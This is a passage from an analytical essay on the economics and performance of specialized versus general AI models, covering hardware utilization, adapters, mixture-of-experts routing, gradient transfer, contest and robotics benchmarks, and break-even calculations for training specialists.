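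Suppose a generalist costs 1 unit per token at full load and a specialist costs 0.1. If the specialist is busy 5 percent of the time, each of its tokens costs 0.1/0.05 = 2 units. If the generalist is busy 60 percent of the time, each of its tokens costs 1/0.6 = 1.67 units. The specialist, though ten times cheaper at full load, then costs 1.2 times as much per token. It would need to be busy more than 6 percent of the time, or nearly an hour and a half a day, to be cheaper than the generalist.

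These percentages are only illustrative, but there is good reason to expect a generalist to be busier. Suppose a service handles an average of 4 requests at a time, and they arrive independently. The number in progress then has a standard deviation of about 2. If the owner buys enough capacity for three standard deviations above the average, the service can handle 10 requests at a time but uses only 40 percent of that capacity on average. If 100 such services share their hardware, the average is 400 and the standard deviation is only 20. The same margin then requires capacity for 460, of which 87 percent is in use on average.

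That figure is close to an old rule for sizing IBM business computers. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* describes the rule as running the machine at 80 percent of capacity and keeping 20 percent for spikes. Demand for AI is less independent than the calculation assumes, because office workers in the same region use it at the same time of day. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has cut usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. A general model that serves many industries and countries still has a steadier load than one that only schedules caregivers.

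A busier model also processes more requests in each batch. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a GPU works most efficiently when it serves many clients at once. A specialized model that serves one client at a time therefore leaves most of its chip's capacity unused, even while it is running.

Unlike the owner of an idle mining ASIC, the owner of an idle specialist model can use the hardware for something else. A 7-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight is a 14-gigabyte file, and the link from the earlier example would reload it in 11 seconds. A company that rents chips by the hour can stop paying for them while the model is idle, or save up requests that aren't urgent and run them all at night. A model that small can also run on a customer's computer, using a chip the customer has already paid for.

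Pooled demand is therefore a strong argument only against specialized models that have chips reserved for them. A company needs to reserve chips when requests are rare but can't be delayed by 11 seconds. That may be the case for a voice assistant, but hardly for a model that reads invoices.

### Many specialists on one base model

Adapters also let specialized models pool their demand by sharing one base model. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B would need 1,600 gigabytes of memory, while one base model with a hundred rank-16 adapters would need about 25 gigabytes.

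The server batches requests for different specialists together. It multiplies all the inputs by the shared weights at once, then adds each request's own correction, which increases the arithmetic by about half a percent. If twelve specialists would each keep a chip busy 5 percent of the time, together they can keep one busy 60 percent of the time. With the earlier numbers, their tokens cost 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 units, a tenth of the generalist's 1.67, so pooling restores the specialists' full advantage.

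This works only if all twelve use the same base model, and the saving comes from that model's small size. Adapters on a large base model can also pool demand, but they still need the large model's computation for every token. The best case for cheap specialists is therefore a small generalist with many adapters, which depends on whether the small generalist can be trained to do the jobs well enough.

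### Whether unused weights are like idle silicon

A general-purpose chip devotes area to circuits that sit idle when a program doesn't need them, whereas a dense generalist model uses all its weights for every token. A chatbot that handles insurance claims multiplies by every weight, including any that help only with poetry. This computation is more like the energy a CPU spends on fetching and decoding instructions, because it recurs at every step. If many of the weights really contribute nothing to claims, a dense generalist is more wasteful than a chip with some idle circuits.

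The skipped experts in a mixture-of-experts model are a closer match. They require no arithmetic, but they occupy memory, which now accounts for most of what AI companies spend on chip components. However, an expert that one user's token skips is usually processing another user's token, whereas a phone's graphics circuits sit idle whenever the phone's owner doesn't need them. If every token used a random 3 percent of the weights, 100 users would together need about 95 percent of them at each step. Real routers don't choose at random, but Epoch AI also finds that above roughly 100 users the rack has to load essentially every expert.

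The waste in running a large mixture of experts therefore depends on how many people use it at once. A provider with hundreds of simultaneous users wastes very little. Someone running Kimi only for themselves would have to keep all 500 gigabytes available to use 16 gigabytes for each token, and might do better with a small dense model.

If each of a model's "expert" blocks handled one subject, such as law or medicine, an owner could keep the one it needed and delete the rest. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this holds by recording which experts five models used for text on mathematics, medicine, law and other subjects. It gave each subject an isolation score, which is 0 if a model uses the same experts in the same proportions as for other subjects and 1 if it uses entirely different ones. On legal text, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights scored 0.56, DeepSeek-R1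 scored 0.39 and GLM-4.6 scored 0.38, so in all three the experts used for law overlapped substantially with those used for other subjects.

These scores measure how often a model uses an expert, not what would happen without it. Wang, Lu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing just a few experts made a model collapse. They also report large gains from fine-tuning that concentrated on the experts used most for a subject, using 15 percent of the original training resources. A mixture of experts may therefore be easier to specialize by training it than by removing experts.

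### How many copies the world can run

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GPUs in GB200 and GB300 racks, roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that these chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi if every request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. The higher figure is about 7 million tokens a month for each person on Earth, and the lower one is about 150,000.

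Epoch AI estimated that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold. These figures are all rough, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models in use today are. In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably near, if it hadn't already begun.

Supply has since grown somewhat faster than that. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. The capacity figure comes from an index, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. This makes it a better measure for agents, whose long conversations put much of the load on memory. Even so, capacity grew less than half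 as fast as the demand that Epoch AI reported.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, limits how many more chips companies can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected memory shipments to estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could continuously run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 11 to 57 times as many. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also a generalist, so a company can save a great deal by choosing a cheaper generalist before it considers a specialist.

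Adding memory to each chip doesn't get around the limit cheaply. Nvidia's B300 has 50 percent more high-bandwidth memory than its B200, which lets it produce more output when serving many agents, but SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found the two chips quite similar after accounting for total cost of ownership.

Electricity is another limit. At the GB300 rate of 61,400 agents per megawatt, the chips for 1.9 billion agents would draw about 31 gigawatts, before cooling and networking. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026.

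If chips stay scarce, Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and to be used mostly for work valuable enough to justify the price, such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller models. A tenfold saving per token would then be worth a lot of effort. Li and Bye think there could instead be more agents than work for them to do. In that case, computing would get cheaper, and fewer companies would train a specialized model just to save on it.

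## Whether learning one task helps with another

Enlarging the graphics circuit on a phone chip doesn't improve the circuit that processes speech, which may have to shrink to make room. In a neural network, the same weights serve many tasks, so training on one task can change performance on another. This transfer can help or harm, and that determines whether training a model on many tasks is an advantage or a disadvantage.

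### How training on one task affects another

Training follows a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss (the measure of error) would rise if that weight increased. Suppose a model is learning tasks A and B, whose gradients are *gA* and *gB*. A training step on task B subtracts *η* times *gB* from the weights, where *η* is the learning rate. If the step is small, it changes the loss on task A by about

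−*η*(*gA* · *gB*)

The dot means multiplying the two numbers for each weight and adding up the results.

For example, in a network with two weights, let *gA* be (3, 1) and *η* be 0.01. If *gB* is (2, −1), the product is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so a step on B lowers the loss on A by about 0.05. If *gB* is (−2, 1), the product is −5, and a step on B raises the loss on A by about 0.05. If *gB* is (1, −3), the product is zero, and the loss on A hardly changes.

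The gradients from two tasks tend to point in similar directions when the tasks need the same skill. Contracts and medical records both contain long sentences, so a training step that helps a model follow them in one will probably help in the other. Gradients conflict when two tasks need different answers to what looks like the same question. If two insurers have opposite rules about water damage, training on one insurer's examples undoes some of what the model learned from the other's. Naming the insurer in the prompt can remove the conflict if the network has enough capacity to learn both rules.

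For a developer who only cares about task A, positive transfer isn't a sufficient reason to train on B. The same computation could be used for another step on A, which would lower A's loss by about *η*(*gA* · *gA*). In the example, that reduction is 0.10, twice the reduction from training on the helpful version of B. Training on B becomes the better choice when A has so few examples that the model starts to memorize them. Broad training should therefore help most with tasks that have little data.

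Curvature, which the formula's approximation ignores, helps explain why fine-tuned models forget. When a model has finished learning task A, *gA* is close to zero, so the formula predicts that a step on B will barely affect A. But the weights are then near a minimum of the loss on A, where moving in almost any direction raises it. Each step on B can therefore cause a small increase in the loss on A, and over thousands of steps these can add up to a large one. Mixing in examples of A helps because they push the weights back toward the minimum.

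### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, make the fullest recent argument that breadth is a burden. They want researchers to stop aiming at AGI and instead aim for AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't.

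Goldfeder and colleagues begin by arguing that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that beat him easily aren't especially hard to write. They think people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they are unable to learn. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. His argument is close to Shapira's about universal machines. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

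Their main argument for specialization is that resources are finite, so a system that concentrates its energy on a few tasks should do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over many. They add that tasks can interfere with each other by competing for a network's capacity or producing conflicting gradients. They see the use of mixture-of-experts models as an acknowledgment of this problem. They also argue that planning can become impractically slow when a system has to be ready for any environment, while a specialist can ignore most environments. They conclude that the same AI shouldn't handle both protein folding and laundry.

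The argument from finite resources is stronger for chips than for models, because computation spent training a model on one task may also improve its performance on another. Goldfeder and colleagues want their AI to acquire generic knowledge from large amounts of unlabeled data before it specializes. Large language models begin in much the same way, so the proposed specialists may start out as generalists.

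Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, collects evidence from psychology that human expertise is narrow. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases. In one experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and attacking from several directions. They then tried to work out how to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the tissue around it. Only 3 of 15 thought of aiming several weak rays at it from different sides. In other versions of the experiment, researchers told people to use the story, and at least three-quarters found all or part of the solution. Kilov infers that if human experts count as intelligent, a collection of millions of specialized modules could count as a general intelligence.

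Most of these findings show an absence of transfer rather than harm. Neurologists may lack the time to learn cardiology, but time limits models less because every copy shares the same training. A few of Kilov's examples do show harm. Expert bridge players had more trouble than weaker ones adapting to arbitrary rule changes, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law. But these experts struggled because they knew one version of a task too well, a problem that applies to specialists at least as much as to generalists.

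### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which a commenter had raised against Shapira too. They summarize it as meaning that no single method works best for every problem. The theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 is more specific. It concerns a finite set of inputs and a finite set of possible scores, and a problem is any function *f* that gives every input a score. A search algorithm tries *m* different inputs, choosing each one in light of the scores so far, and ends up with a list of scores *d*. For any two algorithms *s* and *t*, and any list *d*,

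Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *s*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *t*)

Here *P* is the probability that the algorithm gets that list, and each sum runs over every possible function *f*. If all functions count equally, no algorithm does better on average than any other, or than picking inputs at random.

A related theorem covers learning from examples. Suppose an insurer receives only three kinds of claim, and the training examples show how to decide two of them. Two rules fit those examples, one that approves the third kind and one that rejects it. Any prediction for the third kind is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so if both rules are equally likely, no learning method can do better than chance on those claims.

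In practice, the possible functions aren't equally likely. If the insurer covers fire and flood damage to houses, it probably covers storm damage too, and a model that has learned how insurers usually behave will guess better than chance. Counting all functions equally gives almost all the weight to random tables. For example, a rule that turns the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions into a decision has about a million possible inputs, so writing out its table takes about a million bits. Fewer than one in a thousand such rules can be described in even 11 fewer bits. The tasks people care about usually have far shorter descriptions. One method can beat another on all of those tasks and still have the same average over all functions, because it loses on the random tables.

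The theorem doesn't favor specialists either, because it compares algorithms, and the same training algorithm can produce a specialist or a generalist depending on the examples. It does give Goldfeder and colleagues a good objection to any definition of AGI that requires skill at literally every computable task. To extend that objection to a model that handles both proteins and laundry, they need evidence that learning one would make the model worse at the other. They cite research showing that such interference can occur, but no measurement for that pair of tasks.

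### Programming contests

A fair test would give two developers the same amount of computation and the same examples of a task. One would use all of its computation on that task, and the other would divide its computation among many tasks and add examples of those. None of the comparisons below does quite this. Most come from groups that wanted the best possible score, so they gave their newest system every advantage they could.

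OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist model with two generalists, o1 and its successor, o3. OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by giving o1, its original reasoning model, further reinforcement learning on programming problems. It also designed a procedure for o1-ioi to use at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 600 points in total. The specialist wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped the ones that behaved alike, and ranked the groups to choose 50 submissions. OpenAI designed no such procedure for o3. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation.

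The specialist, o1-ioi, scored 213 points at the 2024 contest, about the middle of the field. On the same problems, o3 later scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673, o1-ioi 2214 and o3 2724. The specialist gained 541 rating points over o1, the model it came from, but only 134 of them came from the extra training. The rest came from the way it chose among its answers. During its training, o3 learned to do some of this work itself, checking its answers by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the results with those of its fast one.

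OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1, and the version of o3 tested on the IOI was also trained on newer data. This comparison therefore can't show whether o3's breadth helped, though it does show that a specialist can lose to the next generalist within months.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results. The Nvidia researchers turned two of the company's general models into programming specialists, called CC models. The smaller, Nano, uses 3 billion weights per token, and the larger, Ultra, uses 55 billion. Both learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model. The table shows the share of points each model earned, or problems it solved, with a single attempt.

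| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 (university contest) | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, general | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC, specialist | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra, general | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC, specialist | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general (the teacher) | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Specialized training greatly improved the small model, Nano, and the resulting Nano-CC roughly equaled the general Ultra while using about an eighteenth as many weights per token. It helped Ultra much less, as Ultra was already good at programming and also got less extra training. GLM-5.2, a generalist, beat both specialists on all three tests, but the models in the table differ in size, age and training, so its lead isn't evidence that breadth helps. Nano and Nano-CC are the same size, but Nano-CC had much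 more training. To isolate the effect of specialization, the group would have had to give a third copy of Nano an equal amount of extra general training.

The Nvidia group then adapted Ultra further for the 2026 contest and let it improve its programs over several rounds of submissions. Under the same limits on time and submissions as the students, it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI outscored every human contestant on an IOI problem set. No general model was tested under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether GLM-5.2 would have done better with the same procedure.

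### From specialists to generalists in mathematics

Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), another contest for school students, may seem to show generalists replacing specialists. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialists, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages that the systems could use, and the computation took two to three days. But AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*.

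A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, solved five problems and scored 35 points. It worked from the ordinary text of the problems and finished within the students' 4.5 hours. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that DeepMind had given this version extra reinforcement learning on mathematical problems and proofs, a collection of good solutions to consult, and some hints about IMO problems. OpenAI had made o1-ioi from o1 in much the same way, and called the result a specialized system. Between 2024 and 2025, DeepMind therefore moved from systems designed for mathematics to a general model with extra training for the contest.

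In 2026, general and specialized AI systems both earned perfect scores on the maths Olympiad problems. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese company's language model was the first AI to do so. Huawei also announced a perfect result. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, and all four scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Axiom is a startup that specializes in mathematics, while the other three are best known for general models. Only seven of the 666 students had a perfect score. Specialized systems may still prove theorems more cheaply or more reliably, but the contest can't show this when both kinds of system get full marks.

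### Proteins

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that greatly improved protein structure prediction in 2021. Its designers built the network around the task, and no chatbot predicted structures nearly as well. But like ChatGPT's illegal chess moves, this is weak evidence about whether learning one task helps with another, because nobody had trained a chatbot on the same protein data.

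Some breadth has helped AlphaFold. The 2021 network was trained to predict structures and also to fill in hidden parts of related protein sequences, which encouraged it to learn how different parts of a protein vary together. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This broader model predicted how drugs attach to proteins more accurately than programs designed only for that job, perhaps because the same physical forces act on all these molecules. Folding laundry has much less in common with predicting protein structures, and Goldfeder and colleagues may be right that learning to do it would contribute nothing.

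### Robots

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, with 40 public robot policies, which are models trained specifically to control robots. Astra controlled simulated robot arms directly, without fine-tuning. At each turn it received camera images and chose where to move the arms, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Across 42 tasks, Astra had the highest average success rate, 22.48 percent, against 19.34 percent for the best robot policy, DM0.5.

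The average hides very different strengths. The last column of this table shows the best result in each category from any of the nine highest-ranked robot policies.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best of nine robot policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
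| Open-ended tasks | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.25% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 24.27% |

Astra did best on tasks where the main difficulty was understanding what to do. It succeeded 60 percent of the time at arranging digits into the largest possible number, while no robot policy succeeded more than 5 percent of the time. It never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59 percent of attempts. Using the best robot policy for each category would have scored 24.27 percent, slightly more than Astra alone. Including Astra among the options would have raised the score to 32.3 percent, though choosing the best option after seeing the results inflates both scores.

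Breadth alone doesn't explain Astra's success. GPT-5.5, an earlier general model from the same company, succeeded only 0.88 percent of the time with the same controls. Astra's original training may also have included robot data, so its ability may not have come from unrelated tasks. The conditions were also unequal. The language models received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot policies did not, and Astra almost certainly used far more computation per movement.

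Two months later, another robotics study found an advantage for specialists. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tested robot policies on 100 simulated household tasks, with ten attempts at each. One policy shared by all the tasks succeeded in 27.2 percent of attempts, while a collection of policies, each trained on a subset of the tasks, succeeded in 40.6 percent.

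The 13-point difference probably overstates the benefit of specialization. For each task, the researchers used earlier evaluations to choose both a policy and the settings for running it, whereas the shared policy was a single saved version. For one half of the tasks, the specialists came from 25 saved versions. The researchers acknowledge that the gain reflects both specialization and these choices, and that they haven't compared the two approaches with equal numbers of weights and equal computation. On the organizers' hidden tests, an entry based on the same kind of policy succeeded only 30.95 percent of the time. The hidden tests may have been harder, and some of the earlier choices may also have fit the public tests too closely.

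The same study contains evidence that broad training helps specialists. The researchers trained policies for 12 of the household tasks from different starting points. Starting from a policy trained on all 100 tasks gave the best results the group found, with success in 39.7 percent of attempts, compared with 13.3 percent when starting from a general vision-and-language model. Some of this improvement came from extra practice rather than transfer, because the 100 tasks include the 12.

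The researchers also describe a robot that dropped a boxing glove on its way to the washing machine, bent down, picked it up and finished the job. The human demonstrations of that task included no such accident. They think the policy reused a skill from another task, though they can't tell which one.

### Specialists that share the same weights

If specialists are better at narrow jobs, they should survive in competition with a generalist. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a small artificial market. Agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step and keeps any reward its own step earns. Every agent also pays rent. Agents that run out of money disappear, and rich ones produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

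Qi and colleagues tested agents on financial research, starting with specialists that could each use only one of four tools. They then added a generalist that could use all four. The generalist multiplied briefly after about ten tasks, then fell back to a single copy, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight copies each. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the agents' written instructions, because the specialists developed precise rules for one kind of work while the generalist accumulated vague advice about everything.

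The market didn't always beat one agent working alone. On financial questions, its average accuracy was 52.5 percent, compared with 45 percent for an agent with every tool. On mathematics problems, it averaged 43.9 percent, below an unrestricted agent's 51.9 percent, though its best run reached 57 percent.

These agents are specialists in a much weaker sense than AlphaFold, because they all use the same model weights and differ only in their instructions and tools. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether broad training makes a model worse at narrow work, since every specialist had the same broad training as the generalist. It does show that dividing up the work can help even when nobody trains a separate model for each part.

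## Whether AI models escape the economics of volume

A company that designs a leading-edge chip has to sell a great many copies to recover its costs. A company that trains a leading AI model has the same problem on a larger scale, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may spend less than the price of a car. Even a cheap specialized model can lose money, because the general model it replaces keeps getting cheaper.

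### What developers pay in advance

When people quote a model's cost, they usually mean the cost of the final training run, which produces the released weights. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of AI prices, puts it at $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3. The most expensive run as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

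AI labs use more computing on experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release than on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up less than 10 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024. At MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company, final runs took 22.6 percent of the $141 million spent on R&D computing, or about $32 million for a year's models. R&D staff are also a large expense, accounting for 29 to 49 percent of development costs in an earlier Epoch AI study of frontier models.

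| What the money buys | Fixed cost |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's R&D in the four months before GPT-5 | about $5 billion |
| Design of a large 2-nanometer chip, with nothing to reuse | up to $725 million |
| Final training run of GPT-4.5 | $340 million |
| A year of final training runs at MiniMax | about $32 million |
| Final training run of DeepSeek-V3 | $5.4 million |
| A specialist made with an adapter | tens of dollars of computing, perhaps $20,000 with labor |

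The $20,000 is an assumption that allows for a few weeks of someone's time to prepare examples and test the result. The figure is so low because another company has already paid for the base model. If everyone made specialists from free base models and nobody paid for generalists, it is unclear who would fund the next base model.

The figure for GPT-5 comes from *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), which examines whether the model paid for itself. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months in 2025. In that time the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion running all its models, which left $2 billion to set against the $5 billion of R&D. At the same profit margin, OpenAI would have needed about $15 billion of revenue in those four months to break even, or 1.5 trillion tasks at one cent each. The estimate is rough, because some of that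 R&D will also benefit later models and some of the work behind GPT-5 was done earlier.

Anthropic's more recent results look healthier. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra, and that spending covers more than serving customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts this spending at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Over the year to September, more than 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 each, together supplying three-quarters of its revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. A generalist can evidently recover billions in fixed costs if it has that many customers. Anthropic will need still more of them to afford the spending described in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

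### AI labs as chip factories

In the 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, compared AI labs with chip factories. Both need enormous spending up front, and both depend on research and trade secrets concentrated in a few companies. Karpathy suggested that a lab that trains on Nvidia's GPUs is like a chip company without a factory, while Google, which trains on its own TPUs, is like Intel. Karpathy added that a lab's position is harder to defend because software is so easy to change.

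A 2-nanometer factory costs $28 billion, which is comparable with the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI spent on R&D in 2025. But nobody learns to build a chip factory by buying its chips, whereas a lab's customers can distill its models. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

By Du's figures, OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65 percent to 34 percent between early 2023 and early 2026, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent in 18 months. New companies can therefore enter the market, although the four largest still held 81 percent of it.

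An individual model loses its position even faster. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. They counted each release as a separate version because its weights never change. A typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96 percent within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four-fifths of the share it lost.

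The decline in dollars was smaller than the loss of share suggests. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned almost as much as before. If the market had grown only as fast as the large developers' total revenue, the version's earnings would have dropped by 67 to 78 percent. Assuming similar growth and a 60 percent profit margin, Zhang and colleagues calculate that by its fourth week a version has to be earning at an annual rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost. For a version that cost $340 million to develop, that is roughly $1 billion a year.

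Karpathy's comparison works better for a lab's know-how than for its models. When a release puts a developer ahead of its main rivals, the lead shrinks by about 40 to 50 percent a year, much more slowly than the version's own share of revenue. Developers also reuse the data, methods and infrastructure behind one model in the next. A chip factory likewise keeps its experience from one generation, but it can also keep selling older chips for many years, while developers typically stop serving a model version after 16 months.

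### Whether many small models would be cheaper to train

In *Generalist AI doesn't scale* (2024), the computer scientist Colin Percival argued that training costs would eventually rule out large generalists. A model with *N* weights needs a number of examples proportional to *N*, because with fewer it would memorize them. Processing each example also takes computation proportional to *N*, so the total computation grows with *N*², and a model ten times as large costs a hundred times as much to train.

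Percival would split the model into *k* specialists, each with *N*/*k* weights and *N*/*k* examples. Training each one would take (*N*/*k*)² units of computation, and training all *k* would take *N*²/*k*. By this estimate, a hundred specialists would need 1 percent as much computation as one generalist with the same total number of weights. A small "dispatcher" model would send each question to the right specialist.

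The square law is a fair approximation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship, assuming that the number of weights grows with the square root of training computation. Percival's division of the examples is the weak point, because it gives one specialist medicine and another modern art, when both have to learn English and probably some arithmetic and reasoning too.

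Suppose a fraction *s* of the weights and examples is common knowledge that every specialist needs, and only the rest can be divided. Each specialist then has *sN* + (1 − *s*)*N*/*k* weights and as many examples, and training all *k* of them costs

*N*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*s*)²/*k*

The specialists together cost less than the generalist's *N*² only if *s*, the share of the material common to all of them, is below 1/(1 + √*k*), where *k* is the number of specialists. With a hundred specialists, the limit is 9 percent. If half of the material is common, a hundred specialists cost about 25 times as much as the generalist, because each of them learns that half again. The total cost is lowest with (1 − *s*)/*s* specialists. When a tenth of the material is common, that number is nine, and they cost 36 percent as much as the generalist, so Percival's saving is real in that case but limited.

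A developer can avoid the repetition by training the common part once, as a generalist model, and making every specialist from that model. Developers usually make specialists this way today.

A mixture-of-experts model achieves part of Percival's saving within a single general model. Its router resembles the dispatcher, and training on each token uses only some of the weights. DeepSeek-V3 has this design, which Du credits for the 63-fold difference in cost between that model and GPT-4.5. However, GPT-4.5's training used 115 times as much computation, and GPT-4.5 was probably a much larger model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of size.

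### A break-even volume for specialist models

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. A company has *V* tasks a year. It can pay *F* once for a specialist that then costs *c* per task, or it can use a generalist whose price starts at *p* and falls at a steady rate *r*. After *t* years, the generalist costs *p*e^(−*rt*) per task. The specialist saves money until the generalist's price has fallen to *c*, which takes ln(*p*/*c*)/*r* years. Adding up the savings over that time gives *V*(*p* − *c* − *c* ln(*p*/*c*))/*r*, so the specialist repays its fixed cost if

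*V* > *rF*/(*p* − *c* − *c* ln(*p*/*c*))

Suppose a specialized model costs $20,000 to make and $0.0005 per task to run, while a general model starts at $0.01 per task. If the general model's price falls by about 10 percent a year (*r* = 0.1), the specialized model saves money only above about 250,000 tasks a year. If the price falls tenfold each year (*r* = 2.3), that threshold rises to 5.8 million tasks a year. As with CPUs and specialized chips, rapid progress in the general product makes the specialized one harder to justify.

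The figure of 250,000 holds only if the company uses the specialist for 30 years, which is as unrealistic as the 82 years in Thompson and Spanuth's chip model. If the company replaces the specialist after three years, the break-even volume is about 820,000. With the tenfold fall, the savings end after 16 months anyway.

A company that trains its own model from scratch needs far more tasks to break even. If *F* is $30 million, close to what MiniMax spent on final runs, and prices fall tenfold a year, it needs about 8.6 billion tasks a year, or 43 trillion tokens at 5,000 tokens per task. OpenRouter handled 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026, so the AI market as a whole can support quite a few such models, but few companies have one narrow task on that scale.

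### How fast generalists get cheaper

The result depends heavily on *r*, and estimates vary widely. The investment firm a16z popularized the figure of tenfold a year in 2024. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 5- to 10-fold by counting the cost of completing the whole test, which is a better method because a newer model with cheaper tokens may use more of them to reach the same answer. Prices fell fastest for the best models, at 31-fold a year, and slowest for the weakest, at 1.7-fold. Specialists mostly replace generalists on undemanding tasks, so the slower rate may be closer to what the specialists' owners face.

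Zhang and colleagues found that prices for models of equal capability on OpenRouter fell 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold. Almost all of the drop came from new models, because developers seldom cut the price of an old one. A company therefore benefits from falling prices only if it keeps switching models. If it would otherwise have used one version at a constant price until that version was retired after 16 months, the $20,000 specialized model pays for itself above about 1.6 million tasks a year.

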